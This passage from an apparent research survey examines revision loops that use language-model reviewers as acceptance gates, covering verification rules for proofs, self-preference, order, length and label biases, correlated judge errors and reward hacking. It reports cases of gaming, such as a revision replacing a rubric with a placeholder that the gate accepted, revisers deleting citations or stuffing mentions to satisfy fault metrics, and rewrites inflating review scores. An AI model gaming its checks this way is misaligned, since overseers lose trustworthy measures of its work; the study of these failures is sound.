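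A loop could test the factual claims in an essay by checking a random sample of them against the source. If four of the essay's 40 claims are wrong and a check always reveals an error, checking ten claims would miss all four errors 30% of the time, and checking 20 would miss them 5% of the time. These checks provide evidence about the essay's accuracy, but not about whether it is clear or interesting.

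Zhang and colleagues also describe Cho and Sun's method for deciding when a loop of writing and revising should release its output. The method calibrates the reviewer's scores on examples with known outcomes, so its guarantee depends on how closely those examples resemble the new text.

### Several passes in a row

A mathematical proof is also a single text, and systems that write proofs often rely on repeated verdicts. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a model writes a proof, looks for errors in it and corrects them. The system accepts the proof only if it passes the same check five times. With each of three models, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

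If the checks were independent, five passes would be strong evidence that a proof is correct. Suppose a correct proof passes one check 80% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. By Aksu's odds law, five passes would multiply the odds of correctness by (0.8/0.3)⁵, or about 135. But only 33% of correct proofs would pass all five checks, compared with 0.24% of flawed ones.

The law assumes that errors are independent from one check to the next, which is false if the checker always misses a certain flaw. Suppose that 90% of flawed proofs each have a 20% chance of passing any given check, and the other 10% contain a flaw that the checker always misses. The average pass rate is 28%, so if errors were independent, 0.17% of flawed proofs would pass five checks. The actual share is about 10%, and nearly all of those proofs contain the flaw that the checker misses.

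Huang and Yang did not measure their checker's accuracy, but they observed that it seldom missed critical errors. A later test was less favourable. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the same system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 advanced problems. After each failed check, the system corrected its solution and restarted the count of passes. A run ended without a solution after ten failures in a row. The team ran up to 100 attempts in parallel until one produced an accepted proof.

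The system accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 problems, but human graders awarded only 24.8% of the available points, or about 52 out of 210. A perfect proof earns seven points, so at most seven proofs were perfect. At least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs were therefore flawed, even though each had passed five checks in a row. Running many attempts makes this worse because it creates more chances to produce a proof with a flaw the checks can't detect. The loop still helped, since the same model scored 17.6% without it.

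Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. They report that majority voting hardly improves on a single check, and arithmetic suggests why. If a checker notices a subtle flaw in 30% of its readings, a majority of nine readings will catch it only 10% of the time, but at least one will catch it 96% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more correct proofs, and with a 5% false-alarm rate per reading, nine readings would reject 37% of them.

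Their best version reads the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini on 300 graded proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%. The team also examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the graders had accepted, and found critical errors in nine, so some of these rejections were justified. Of 20 such rejections by the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were based on nonsensical objections.

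Other proof systems combine verdicts differently:

| System | A proof passes if |
|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | it passes the same check five times in a row |
| *ProofCouncil* | the regular critic accepts it, and then a new critic does too |
| *Stellar Colosseum* | none of several reviews finds a concrete fatal defect |
| *Reasoning Cache* | its average over several checks is a perfect score |
| *TCSAlgBench* | at least two of three separately sampled votes accept it |

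*ProofCouncil* (2026) adds a critic that has not seen earlier versions, because the regular critic's judgement may depend on earlier exchanges. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) does not let general approval outweigh a specific defect. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) requires a perfect average, which means every score must be perfect, but it returns its highest-scoring proof if it runs out of rounds. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) is the most lenient of the five.

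A unanimity rule can also reject a proof for reasons unrelated to the proof. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) required three models to approve any claimed solution to an open problem in coding theory. In ten of 12 reviews, the Claude checker returned an error or an unreadable reply. The system recorded these failures as ordinary rejections, so acceptance was impossible in those cases. It should have recorded missing verdicts separately and queried the checker again.

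The same experiment shows why one checker may not be enough. Gemini approved three claimed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected. No expert has settled which verdicts were correct, but a system with Gemini as its only checker would have reported all three as solutions.

Rules of this kind suit proofs because a single fatal error is enough to reject a proof. A strict reviewer can always find something to criticise in an essay, so a rule that demands a flawless draft might never accept anything. For essays, the natural equivalent is to require the candidate to beat the incumbent several times in a row. If the reviewer cannot tell the two drafts apart, the candidate wins five times in a row 3% of the time, as in the fixed binomial test. But a real improvement that the reviewer prefers 80% of the time would win all five comparisons only 33% of the time. A worse draft that the reviewer prefers equally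 often because of its length would be accepted at the same rate.

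## Does it matter which model reviews and what it is shown?

Asking the same reviewer again gives a clearer picture of its preferences but doesn't make them fairer. The alternatives are to change the reviewer or what it reads. Many loops use the same model to revise and review, and that model may favour its own writing.

That worry covers two separate biases. A model might prefer its own text to someone else's, and it might reject a correct fix to a draft it wrote. The preference matters most in the first round, when the model's rewrite is compared with a draft by a person or another model. Once the rewrite becomes the current draft, both drafts in each comparison come from the same model, so a constant preference favors neither. Rejecting correct fixes would do harm in every round.

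### Do models refuse fixes to their own drafts?

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tests only for refusal. The study used IFEval's official checker to decide which edits counted as fixes, because a model's own preferences could have affected the result. The checker covers instructions such as "respond in all capital letters". To count as a fix, an edit had to satisfy a constraint that the draft had failed, without breaking any that the draft already met.

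Each fix then went to two models. The model that wrote the draft reviewed the fix in the same conversation, so it needed no label identifying the text as its own. A model from another family saw the same draft and edit in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had approved the fix.

Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, models reviewing fixes to their own drafts rejected slightly fewer than outside models did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher for models reviewing their own drafts, so there is no sign that models defend their own work. But the outside models' rejection rates varied widely depending on whose drafts they judged, while the rates for models reviewing their own drafts all lay between 14% and 18%. If the outside models were unusually strict,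 the comparison could have hidden a real reluctance among models to accept fixes to their own drafts.

In 38 of 39 rejections, the author's stated reason was a fault in the fix, such as an added name spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme. Some of these rejections may have been right, since the checker tests only the constraints. The edits were also small and mechanical, and a model might react differently to a correction of its argument or style.

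### Do models favour their own text?

The same study summarises two 2024 findings on models' bias towards their own text. Panickssery and colleagues reported that models recognise and prefer their own outputs, and that stronger recognition correlated with stronger preference. Wenda Xu and colleagues reported that repeated self-refinement amplified this bias in translation, constrained writing and reasoning.

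Later work has greatly reduced the estimate of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, with a new control. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is better, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. The study therefore also measured how often the judge picked another model's wrong answer to the same question. If it does so just as often, it is judging poorly but not favouring itself. The judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

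The self-preference that remained after the correction was larger for bigger models in at least one family. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3 billion parameters showed none, but it was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The four repeated studies did not include the finding about self-refinement, which matters most for a revision loop, so that finding still rests on the 2024 work.

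In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer their own work when writing style plays no part. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the sets without knowing who had chosen them. GPT-5.5 gave its own sets an average of 5.78 out of 7 and the others 4.92. But most judges gave good sets high marks, and after the team controlled for quality and each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly every set the same marks. The experiment cannot rule out that models prefer their own prose, because they rated only sets of ingredients.

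*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used 90 prose texts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a judge from each company. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than the texts' quality and the judge's severity would predict. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. The direction of the bias can also change with the task or the model version. In *Caesar* (2026), which evaluates a web-research agent, a Claude judge scored its own family higher than the other judges did.

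Some current judges thus still show self-preference, but it is modest. If Gemini 4 Argon served as the gate and compared its own rewrite with an OpenAI model's draft, the rewrite would start about half a point ahead. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 both wrote and judged the rewrite, the rewrite would start slightly behind.

### When the candidate always comes second

Besides the preference for stylistic edits, the order, length and labels of the drafts can bias a gate. Order bias is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of pairs correctly on their content, but in one pair out of five it ignores the content and picks the second draft. The table shows the share of real fixes accepted (h) and the share of harmful changes accepted (f).

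| Arrangement | h | f | h/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order bias | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Candidate always second | 84% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Candidate always first | 64% | 16% | 4.0 |
| Both orders, candidate must win twice | 64% | 16% | 4.0 |

If the bias favours the candidate's position, the gate lets through many more harmful changes. With the reviser from the earlier example (p = 0.9, r = 0.2), the long-run share of right answers falls from 89% to 82%. A bias towards the incumbent's position only slows the loop. Always putting the candidate in the less favoured position would therefore work as well as asking in both orders and requiring agreement, with half as many calls, but unlike asking twice, it requires knowing which position the reviewer favours.

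In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed more verdicts than asking the judge again with the order unchanged. The swap changed an extra 37 in every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the increase was at most 6. It may still be larger for a gate, because a swap changes more verdicts when the drafts are similar, as in Brocai and Becker's tests.

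Order bias reappears in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A gate needs only those probabilities, and the typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. All eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had an order bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, even though they were instructed to ignore the order. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias by construction. It doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

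### When revisions grow

Length bias matters because revisions often get longer, but its direction has changed since 2024. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward padded answers, but all five 2026 judges were biased against them. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, each 2026 judge changed its verdict at a rate more than 5 percentage points above chance.

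A gate with such a reviewer would resist padding, but it might also reject a real fix that came with padding. The tests used filler that left the content unchanged. Revisers usually add examples, caveats and detail, and no one has measured how these judges treat a revision that is longer because it has more content.

A correlation between length and score does not prove that the reviewer rewards length. In *Caesar*, longer outputs scored higher (r = 0.47), mainly because deep-research systems wrote longer and better answers than simpler systems did.

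The simplest way to prevent padding is to set a word limit in the reviser's prompt and enforce it in the gate's code. If the text has to grow, the user can first test the reviewer by adding filler to a draft and asking whether the padded version or the original is better. A reviewer that picks the padded version will also reward padding in the loop.

### When the reviewer knows which draft is new

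A gate's prompt can reveal which draft is new by calling it the revision or by including a filename such as "draft_v2". *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) tested such a cue by adding a one-sentence claim of careful, professional revision to otherwise unchanged answers. Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by an average of 0.78 points out of ten, and by 1.15 on one benchmark. A gate using that model could accept an unchanged draft because of the label alone.

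Stronger judges may be less susceptible. Several kinds of favourable cue raised GPT-4.1's scores by an average of only 0.02 points, although that average could hide an effect of this particular cue. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six judges scored refined answers with and without seeing their revision history. The history raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for two, always by less than 0.3 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used a date as the cue. On creative writing, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16% towards texts labelled as new, and Gemini's by 4%.

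Author labels can shift the score of an individual text even when their average effect is small. In another experiment, Popov had three judges repeatedly score four of his own texts under six filenames that suggested different authors. The average effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten. But when the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. These effects largely cancel in an average over many texts, but a gate accepts or rejects each text separately.

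Swapping the order does not help here, because the label moves with the text. The gate should give both drafts neutral names, assigned at random, and remove any metadata and any sentences that describe a draft as revised. It should also remove labels that say whose draft it is. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a set of story ingredients about 0.4 points higher (out of 7) when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another language model's, regardless of who had actually chosen it.

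### Withholding the instructions and sources

Hiding a draft's history from the reviewer makes the comparison fairer, but the reviewer still needs to see the task, because hiding that can ruin the text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what happens when a system revises its answers on the advice of a judge that lacks essential material. All three work for a company, Hosho, and provide their prompts and detailed results only on request.

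In the main experiments, small open models wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported faults, and the writer revised its answer once. Automatic checks then scored the result without using the judge. What the team withheld depended on the benchmark:

- On IFEval, the judge saw the response but not the instruction.
- On HaluEval, a question-answering test, it saw the question and the answer but not the source of the facts.
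- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it saw the solution but not the problem.

| Feedback to the writer | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval, right answers | GSM8K, right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checker's own result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

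Bad advice caused the damage on IFEval. The writers fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 after receiving the uninformed judge's reports, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when they were only told to revise. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed elsewhere.

The loss also grew with further rounds. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2.

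Most real reviewers see at least part of the task, so the main IFEval result, where the judge saw none of it, overstates the danger for most loops. In a later, milder test, the judge saw the user's request without its requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share still fell by 8.0 points, and by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repetitions. This is probably the best estimate for a system whose reviewer sees only part of the instructions.

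The other benchmarks give weaker evidence. On HaluEval, the loss of 3.7 points was hardly larger than the 3.0 points lost after a bare instruction to revise. On GSM8K, the loss could be due to chance, and the bare instruction did far more harm, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, scores fell by 9.2 points on IFEval, 7.3 on HaluEval and 3.7 on GSM8K without the material, and rose by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points with it.

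These loops had no gate, and a gate could have blocked the damage only if its reviewer had been shown the constraints. A reviewer that isn't told an answer must be in capitals has no reason to reject a revision in lower case. In the bread example, a reviewer that isn't shown the 60-word limit might approve an extra sentence that takes the answer over it.

### How much does the reviewer need?

The reviewer needs the instructions the draft must follow and the sources it must agree with, though sharing the reviser's whole context can encourage reward hacking. Even incomplete instructions help. Kumar and colleagues found that scores rose by 4.2 points with a judge that had 63% of the IFEval constraints and by 4.8 with a judge that had all of them, but fell by 12.0 with a judge that had none.

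The relevance of the sources a judge sees matters more than their quantity. In tests on answers written from retrieved passages, a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In another test, a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9, so giving the judge poor search results can be worse than giving it none.

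Showing the reviewer a reference answer in place of the source is risky. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Most of the team's advance numerical predictions were wrong, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks.

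### Does a stronger or different model help?

A stronger model does not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared how well three judges could decide whether claims agreed with a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% (chance is 50%). With it, the range was 77.5% to 79.5%. Providing the document therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points, compared with a gap of about two points between the best and worst judges.

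Using a different model for review avoids self-preference and can also improve judgement. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b rejected far fewer right answers than Gemini did when reviewing its own work. But a different model may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models, reports that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate or when they share characteristics. A strong reviewer will miss fewer errors, but the ones it misses are therefore more likely to be errors that a strong reviser also makes.

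A reviewer model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. These models were answering questions, not comparing drafts, so the rates for reviewers may differ.

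### How many opinions does a panel add?

Studies of judge panels find the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the earlier formula for correlated readings, the panel is equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

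*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict from this panel is no stronger evidence than agreement among three or four independent judges. Judges from the same model family shared more errors on one dataset, so mixing families may help a little. However, changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

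The formula also implies that most of the benefit of adding judges comes from the first few. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and nine to 2.2, and the limit is 2.6 however many are added. The ten-judge panel's result implies a correlation of about 0.2, which would raise the limit to about 5.

A panel of reviewers works best against biases that differ between its members. If Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both compared a Gemini rewrite with a human draft, averaging their scores would halve the extra score Argon gives its own family, provided that Sonnet had no bias. A panel helps much less against cues that mislead every judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and 2026 language-model judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. When the cue was an emotional tone, some rewrites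 changed the verdicts of almost all the language-model judges, while others changed almost none.

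## Do rising reviewer scores mean better drafts?

A revision loop can raise its reviewer's scores by improving the draft, by luck, or by exploiting something the reviewer overrates, which is called reward hacking. The loop's own reviewer cannot distinguish reward hacking from improvement, because it makes the same error every time. Another model may share only part of that error. People's judgments are usually closer to the standard that matters, although people can also prefer style to substance. A study's value therefore depends heavily on who judged the drafts.

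### How selection favours a reviewer's errors

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) explains that keeping the high-scoring drafts is enough to cause reward hacking, even if the reviser doesn't intend to cheat. If a reviewer overrates confident openings, drafts that happen to have one survive more often, and the next revisions start from them.

An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The harm depends on how much the error varies from draft to draft compared with true quality. Suppose that revisions change true quality and reviewer bias independently, that both changes average zero, and that they follow normal distributions with variances V_q and V_b. Leaving noise aside, the share of a rise in judged score that is real is on average

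real share = V_q / (V_q + V_b)

Early in a loop, changes in quality from each revision might have a standard deviation of 2 points and changes in the reviewer's bias 1 point, so on average 80% of a rise in score is real. Later, the reviser has fixed the faults it can fix but can keep rephrasing the text. If the standard deviation for quality falls to half a point while the one for bias stays at 1 point, only 20% of a rise is real. The share can be negative if the changes that please the reviewer also tend to harm the draft. If changes in quality and bias have a correlation of −0.8 in the late case, true quality falls by an average of a third of a point for each point the score rises.

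True quality can eventually fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi cites. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives the best number of samples for an imperfect judge to choose from. In its tests on school mathematics with Llama-3-8B, the error fell and then rose as the number of samples grew.

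*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using a model judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control with the same data and algorithm but rewards from the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate hardly moved. This shows that the judge's errors caused the inflated pass rate. The size of the effect does not carry over to a revision loop, because training changes the model itself.

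Revising an agent's instructions can also raise its scores without making it better at its task. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on loops in commercial use, describes one that revised the instructions of a model that rated qualities of code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever version produced ratings closest to those of experts. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. Because the experts' average was close to 3, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the placeholder.

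### The essay-editing experiment

The classic demonstration of reward hacking in a revision loop is by Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one call to a model gave written feedback on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another call to the same model then revised it. The loop had no acceptance gate, and they ran it with GPT-3.5 and separately with GPT-4.

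Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run, so the raters could not reward an essay for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the reviewer and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The reviewer's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

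Pan and colleagues also varied whether the reviser and the reviewer each saw one or three earlier rounds. The reviewer's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a real one.

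They suggest that the two roles exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But when they had that model score each essay again without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, which counts against this as the main cause. If the model simply liked essays in its own style, it should have overrated them there too. The conversation itself seems to have inflated the scores, perhaps because the reviewer could see that the reviser had followed its advice. A gate can easily avoid this by starting a new conversation for each verdict.

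The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less susceptible, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

No one seems to have repeated this design with current models and human scores for every round. Later studies test parts of it, and most lack the human scores.

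### Scores from the loop's own reviewer

Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, come closest with a recent model. Their system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, turns technical reports into patent drafts. A separate model judge scores each draft five times on five qualities and writes a report on its faults, and the system revises the draft accordingly. In a control, the system revised without seeing the report. These are the judge's average scores out of 10 for nine inventions:

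| Reasoning setting | First draft | After four rounds without the report | After four rounds with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The control achieved 70% of the score gain at the lower setting and about half at the higher one, which suggests that much of the gain came from revision of any kind. The rest may come from better drafts, or from the reviser having read the judge's criteria and written to meet them.

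A patent attorney then scored drafts on the same five qualities, giving 22 matched comparisons with the judge.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

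The overall correlation between the judge's and the attorney's scores was 0.72, but agreement varied widely across parts of the draft. On figures and disclosure, the judge ranked drafts much as the attorney did, although its scores were far too high. On the claims, which define what a patent protects, its average score was almost exactly right, but its ranking was nearly unrelated to the attorney's. A gate depends on the ranking, so the judge's inflated scores for figures would be more useful than its scores for claims.

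With 22 comparisons, any correlation below about 0.42 could be due to chance, and the true values could be much higher than the small correlations in the table. On claims, the judge and the attorney differed by only 0.32 points on average. The drafts probably all got similar marks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Only one attorney scored the drafts. Koike-Akino and colleagues therefore do not treat the rise in the judge's scores as an equal rise in professional quality.

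Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how much a single rewrite can raise a paper's score. They randomly sampled 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and gave a model each paper's source file and a model-written review of it. The model then rewrote the paper for about 25 cents, with no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Regression to the mean cannot explain the rise, because the papers were chosen at random and not for their low scores.

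The edits were mostly stylistic, adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "robust" and "strong". Most of the substantive edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between two papers rising by 6.5%.

The higher scores from all three reviewer models are weaker evidence of better drafts than they seem. Scores from different models correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores, so a rewrite that raises one model's score will often raise the others' too.

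Baumann and colleagues call the practice "paper laundering", but they did not ask people to rate the rewritten papers, so readers might find some of them clearer. Cosmetic edits also raised some scores in *Review Arcade*, which does not settle whether those edits made the papers clearer to readers either.

### Scores from another model

Scores from an outside grader are better evidence, and revision does better on them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one round of feedback raised the outside grader's scores by 1.1 to 22.8 points. One of the two judges that gave feedback, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, so the two models might share preferences. But feedback from the other judge, a Qwen model, produced larger gains in every matched comparison, so a family preference can't explain the result.

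The grader was less independent in another way, because the guiding judge saw its rubric when choosing up to three of eight kinds of improvement. The judge then wrote its advice in a separate call without the rubric. This prevents it from copying the rubric into its advice but still directs the reviser towards what the grader will check. If a revision loses something important that the rubric omits, neither score will show it.

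Zhang and colleagues also used the judges to choose the best of several answers. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty. Choosing from more answers, at least up to forty, did not lead to the decline that *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* describes.

Selecting unfinished answers was riskier. The judge repeatedly scored partial answers and kept the most promising. On science questions, the grader gave Llama-3.1-8B 55.1 when it answered directly, but between 40.5 and 54.8 when a judge chose among its partial answers. The score depended on the judge and rose with more candidates. The method improved most of the other combinations of model and subject.

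### What human readers found

*LLM-REVal* followed simulated submissions through up to six rounds of review. Half of the 200 papers were real ICLR submissions, and a model wrote the other half on the same topics. To save time, that model predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The reviewer model still gave the model-written papers higher scores, 6.21 on average against 5.94, and would have accepted 78% of them compared with 49% of the human-written ones.

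Human annotators compared the 15 pairs of papers on matching topics in which the reviewer model had most strongly favoured the model-written paper over the human-written one. They judged the human-written paper superior in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. These pairs overstate the reviewer model's typical error, but they are the right ones to check because an iterative loop selects drafts with such high scores.

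The reviewer had passed an ordinary validation test beforehand. On 100 other ICLR papers, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.50, and it predicted 73.7% of acceptance decisions. That test was fairly easy because it left out papers with middling scores. More importantly, it contained only human-written papers, so it could not show how the reviewer would score a model's prose. Further tests suggest that the reviewer gives such prose higher scores. When a model reworded 40% of a set of human-written papers while keeping their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

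The human check of revision was more favourable. After one revision, the average score of 22 rejected model-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09. For each fault named in the reviews, annotators compared the relevant paragraphs before and after revision. They excluded 56 faults that rewording could not fix and found an improvement in 81 of the other 174 (47%).

*LLM-REVal* concludes that the process improves papers, but its check supports only the narrower conclusion that the reviser acted usefully on almost half of the criticisms it could address. The check doesn't count damage elsewhere in the paper, and nobody compared the complete versions. It also covers only model-written papers, although the scores of human-written ones rose too.

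After five revisions, 5% of the human-written papers remained below the threshold, including one that ICLR had accepted. Low-scoring human papers more often dealt with risks, bias or limitations, and those whose abstracts used more negative terms tended to score lower. This is only a correlation, but a reviser trying to satisfy such a reviewer could raise the score by softening bad news.

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the strongest human evidence for revision. Its system searches for a rubric whose scores predict how often a paper will be cited. It then revises a paper for up to 120 steps, usually continuing from the version that scores highest on that rubric. The code prevents edits to tables, and the prompt forbids changes to the results.

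Readers with a doctorate in machine learning, or close to one, compared 364 original papers with their revisions without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision for 287 papers, or 79%, and all three preferred it for 174. Revisions received about 74% of the individual votes.

This shows that people can prefer a text that a model has revised to score higher with a model reviewer. It doesn't show how much the long search contributed, because the readers never saw the first revision. On the rubric, borderline papers gained 3.33 points with the search and 1.46 without it. Readers might notice that difference, or the later steps of the search may have added features that only improve the rubric score.

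Even a single round of polishing can please expert readers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-processing papers with simple prompts, such as a request to polish the text. In a pilot study, 20 experts found the new versions clearer and more exciting overall, although many of their comments on language models were negative. A fair test of a long revision loop should therefore compare its output with a single simple revision as well as with the original.

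These results are compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues, because a rewrite can make a paper easier to read without making its findings stronger. A higher score after polishing is correct if the score is meant to measure readability, but it is an error if the score is meant to measure scientific merit, even when readers prefer the polished version.

Jang and colleagues' blind comparison of slide decks also supports revision, but only in a very short loop. None of these human comparisons rules out the pattern in the essay experiment, where the first revision helped and later ones did not.

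### When the loop optimises a list of faults

One alternative to relying on a reviewer's vague preferences is to measure specific faults. *Science or Slop?* defines six faults common in model-written papers, including sections that repeat earlier ones, tables that no other section mentions, and citations that the text never relates to other work. The study revised 390 model-written papers for three rounds by several methods and compared the results with human-written papers on similar problems.

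Many of these faults remained after revision guided by a reviewer model, and also after a plain request to improve the paper. Evidently, either the reviewer missed them or its feedback did not lead the reviser to fix them.

When the study instead gave the reviser the definitions and locations of the faults, some measures fell quickly, but often for the wrong reason. In one paper, the reviser removed a repeated sentence along with the four citations it contained. In another, it mentioned three sections, three tables and two figures in the conclusion, so hardly anything remained unmentioned. Both papers had improved according to the measures. On several faults, the revised papers passed the average for human-written papers and kept moving away from it.

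The study's own system adds a check after each revision. A second model compares every changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experimental records and the code, and restores the old paragraph if they don't support the change. In the second example, this system added a single reference to the relevant table and stated what the table showed. The remaining distance from human-written papers was 63% smaller than with the best ordinary method.

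Removing the check shows how misleading the measures can be. Without it, the papers were closer to human-written ones, at a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the full system, but 23% of rounds failed the tests that protect such things as reported numbers and citations. The full system never failed these tests. The study measured success by its own measures and these tests, so it remains unknown whether readers would prefer the repaired papers.

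### How to detect divergence

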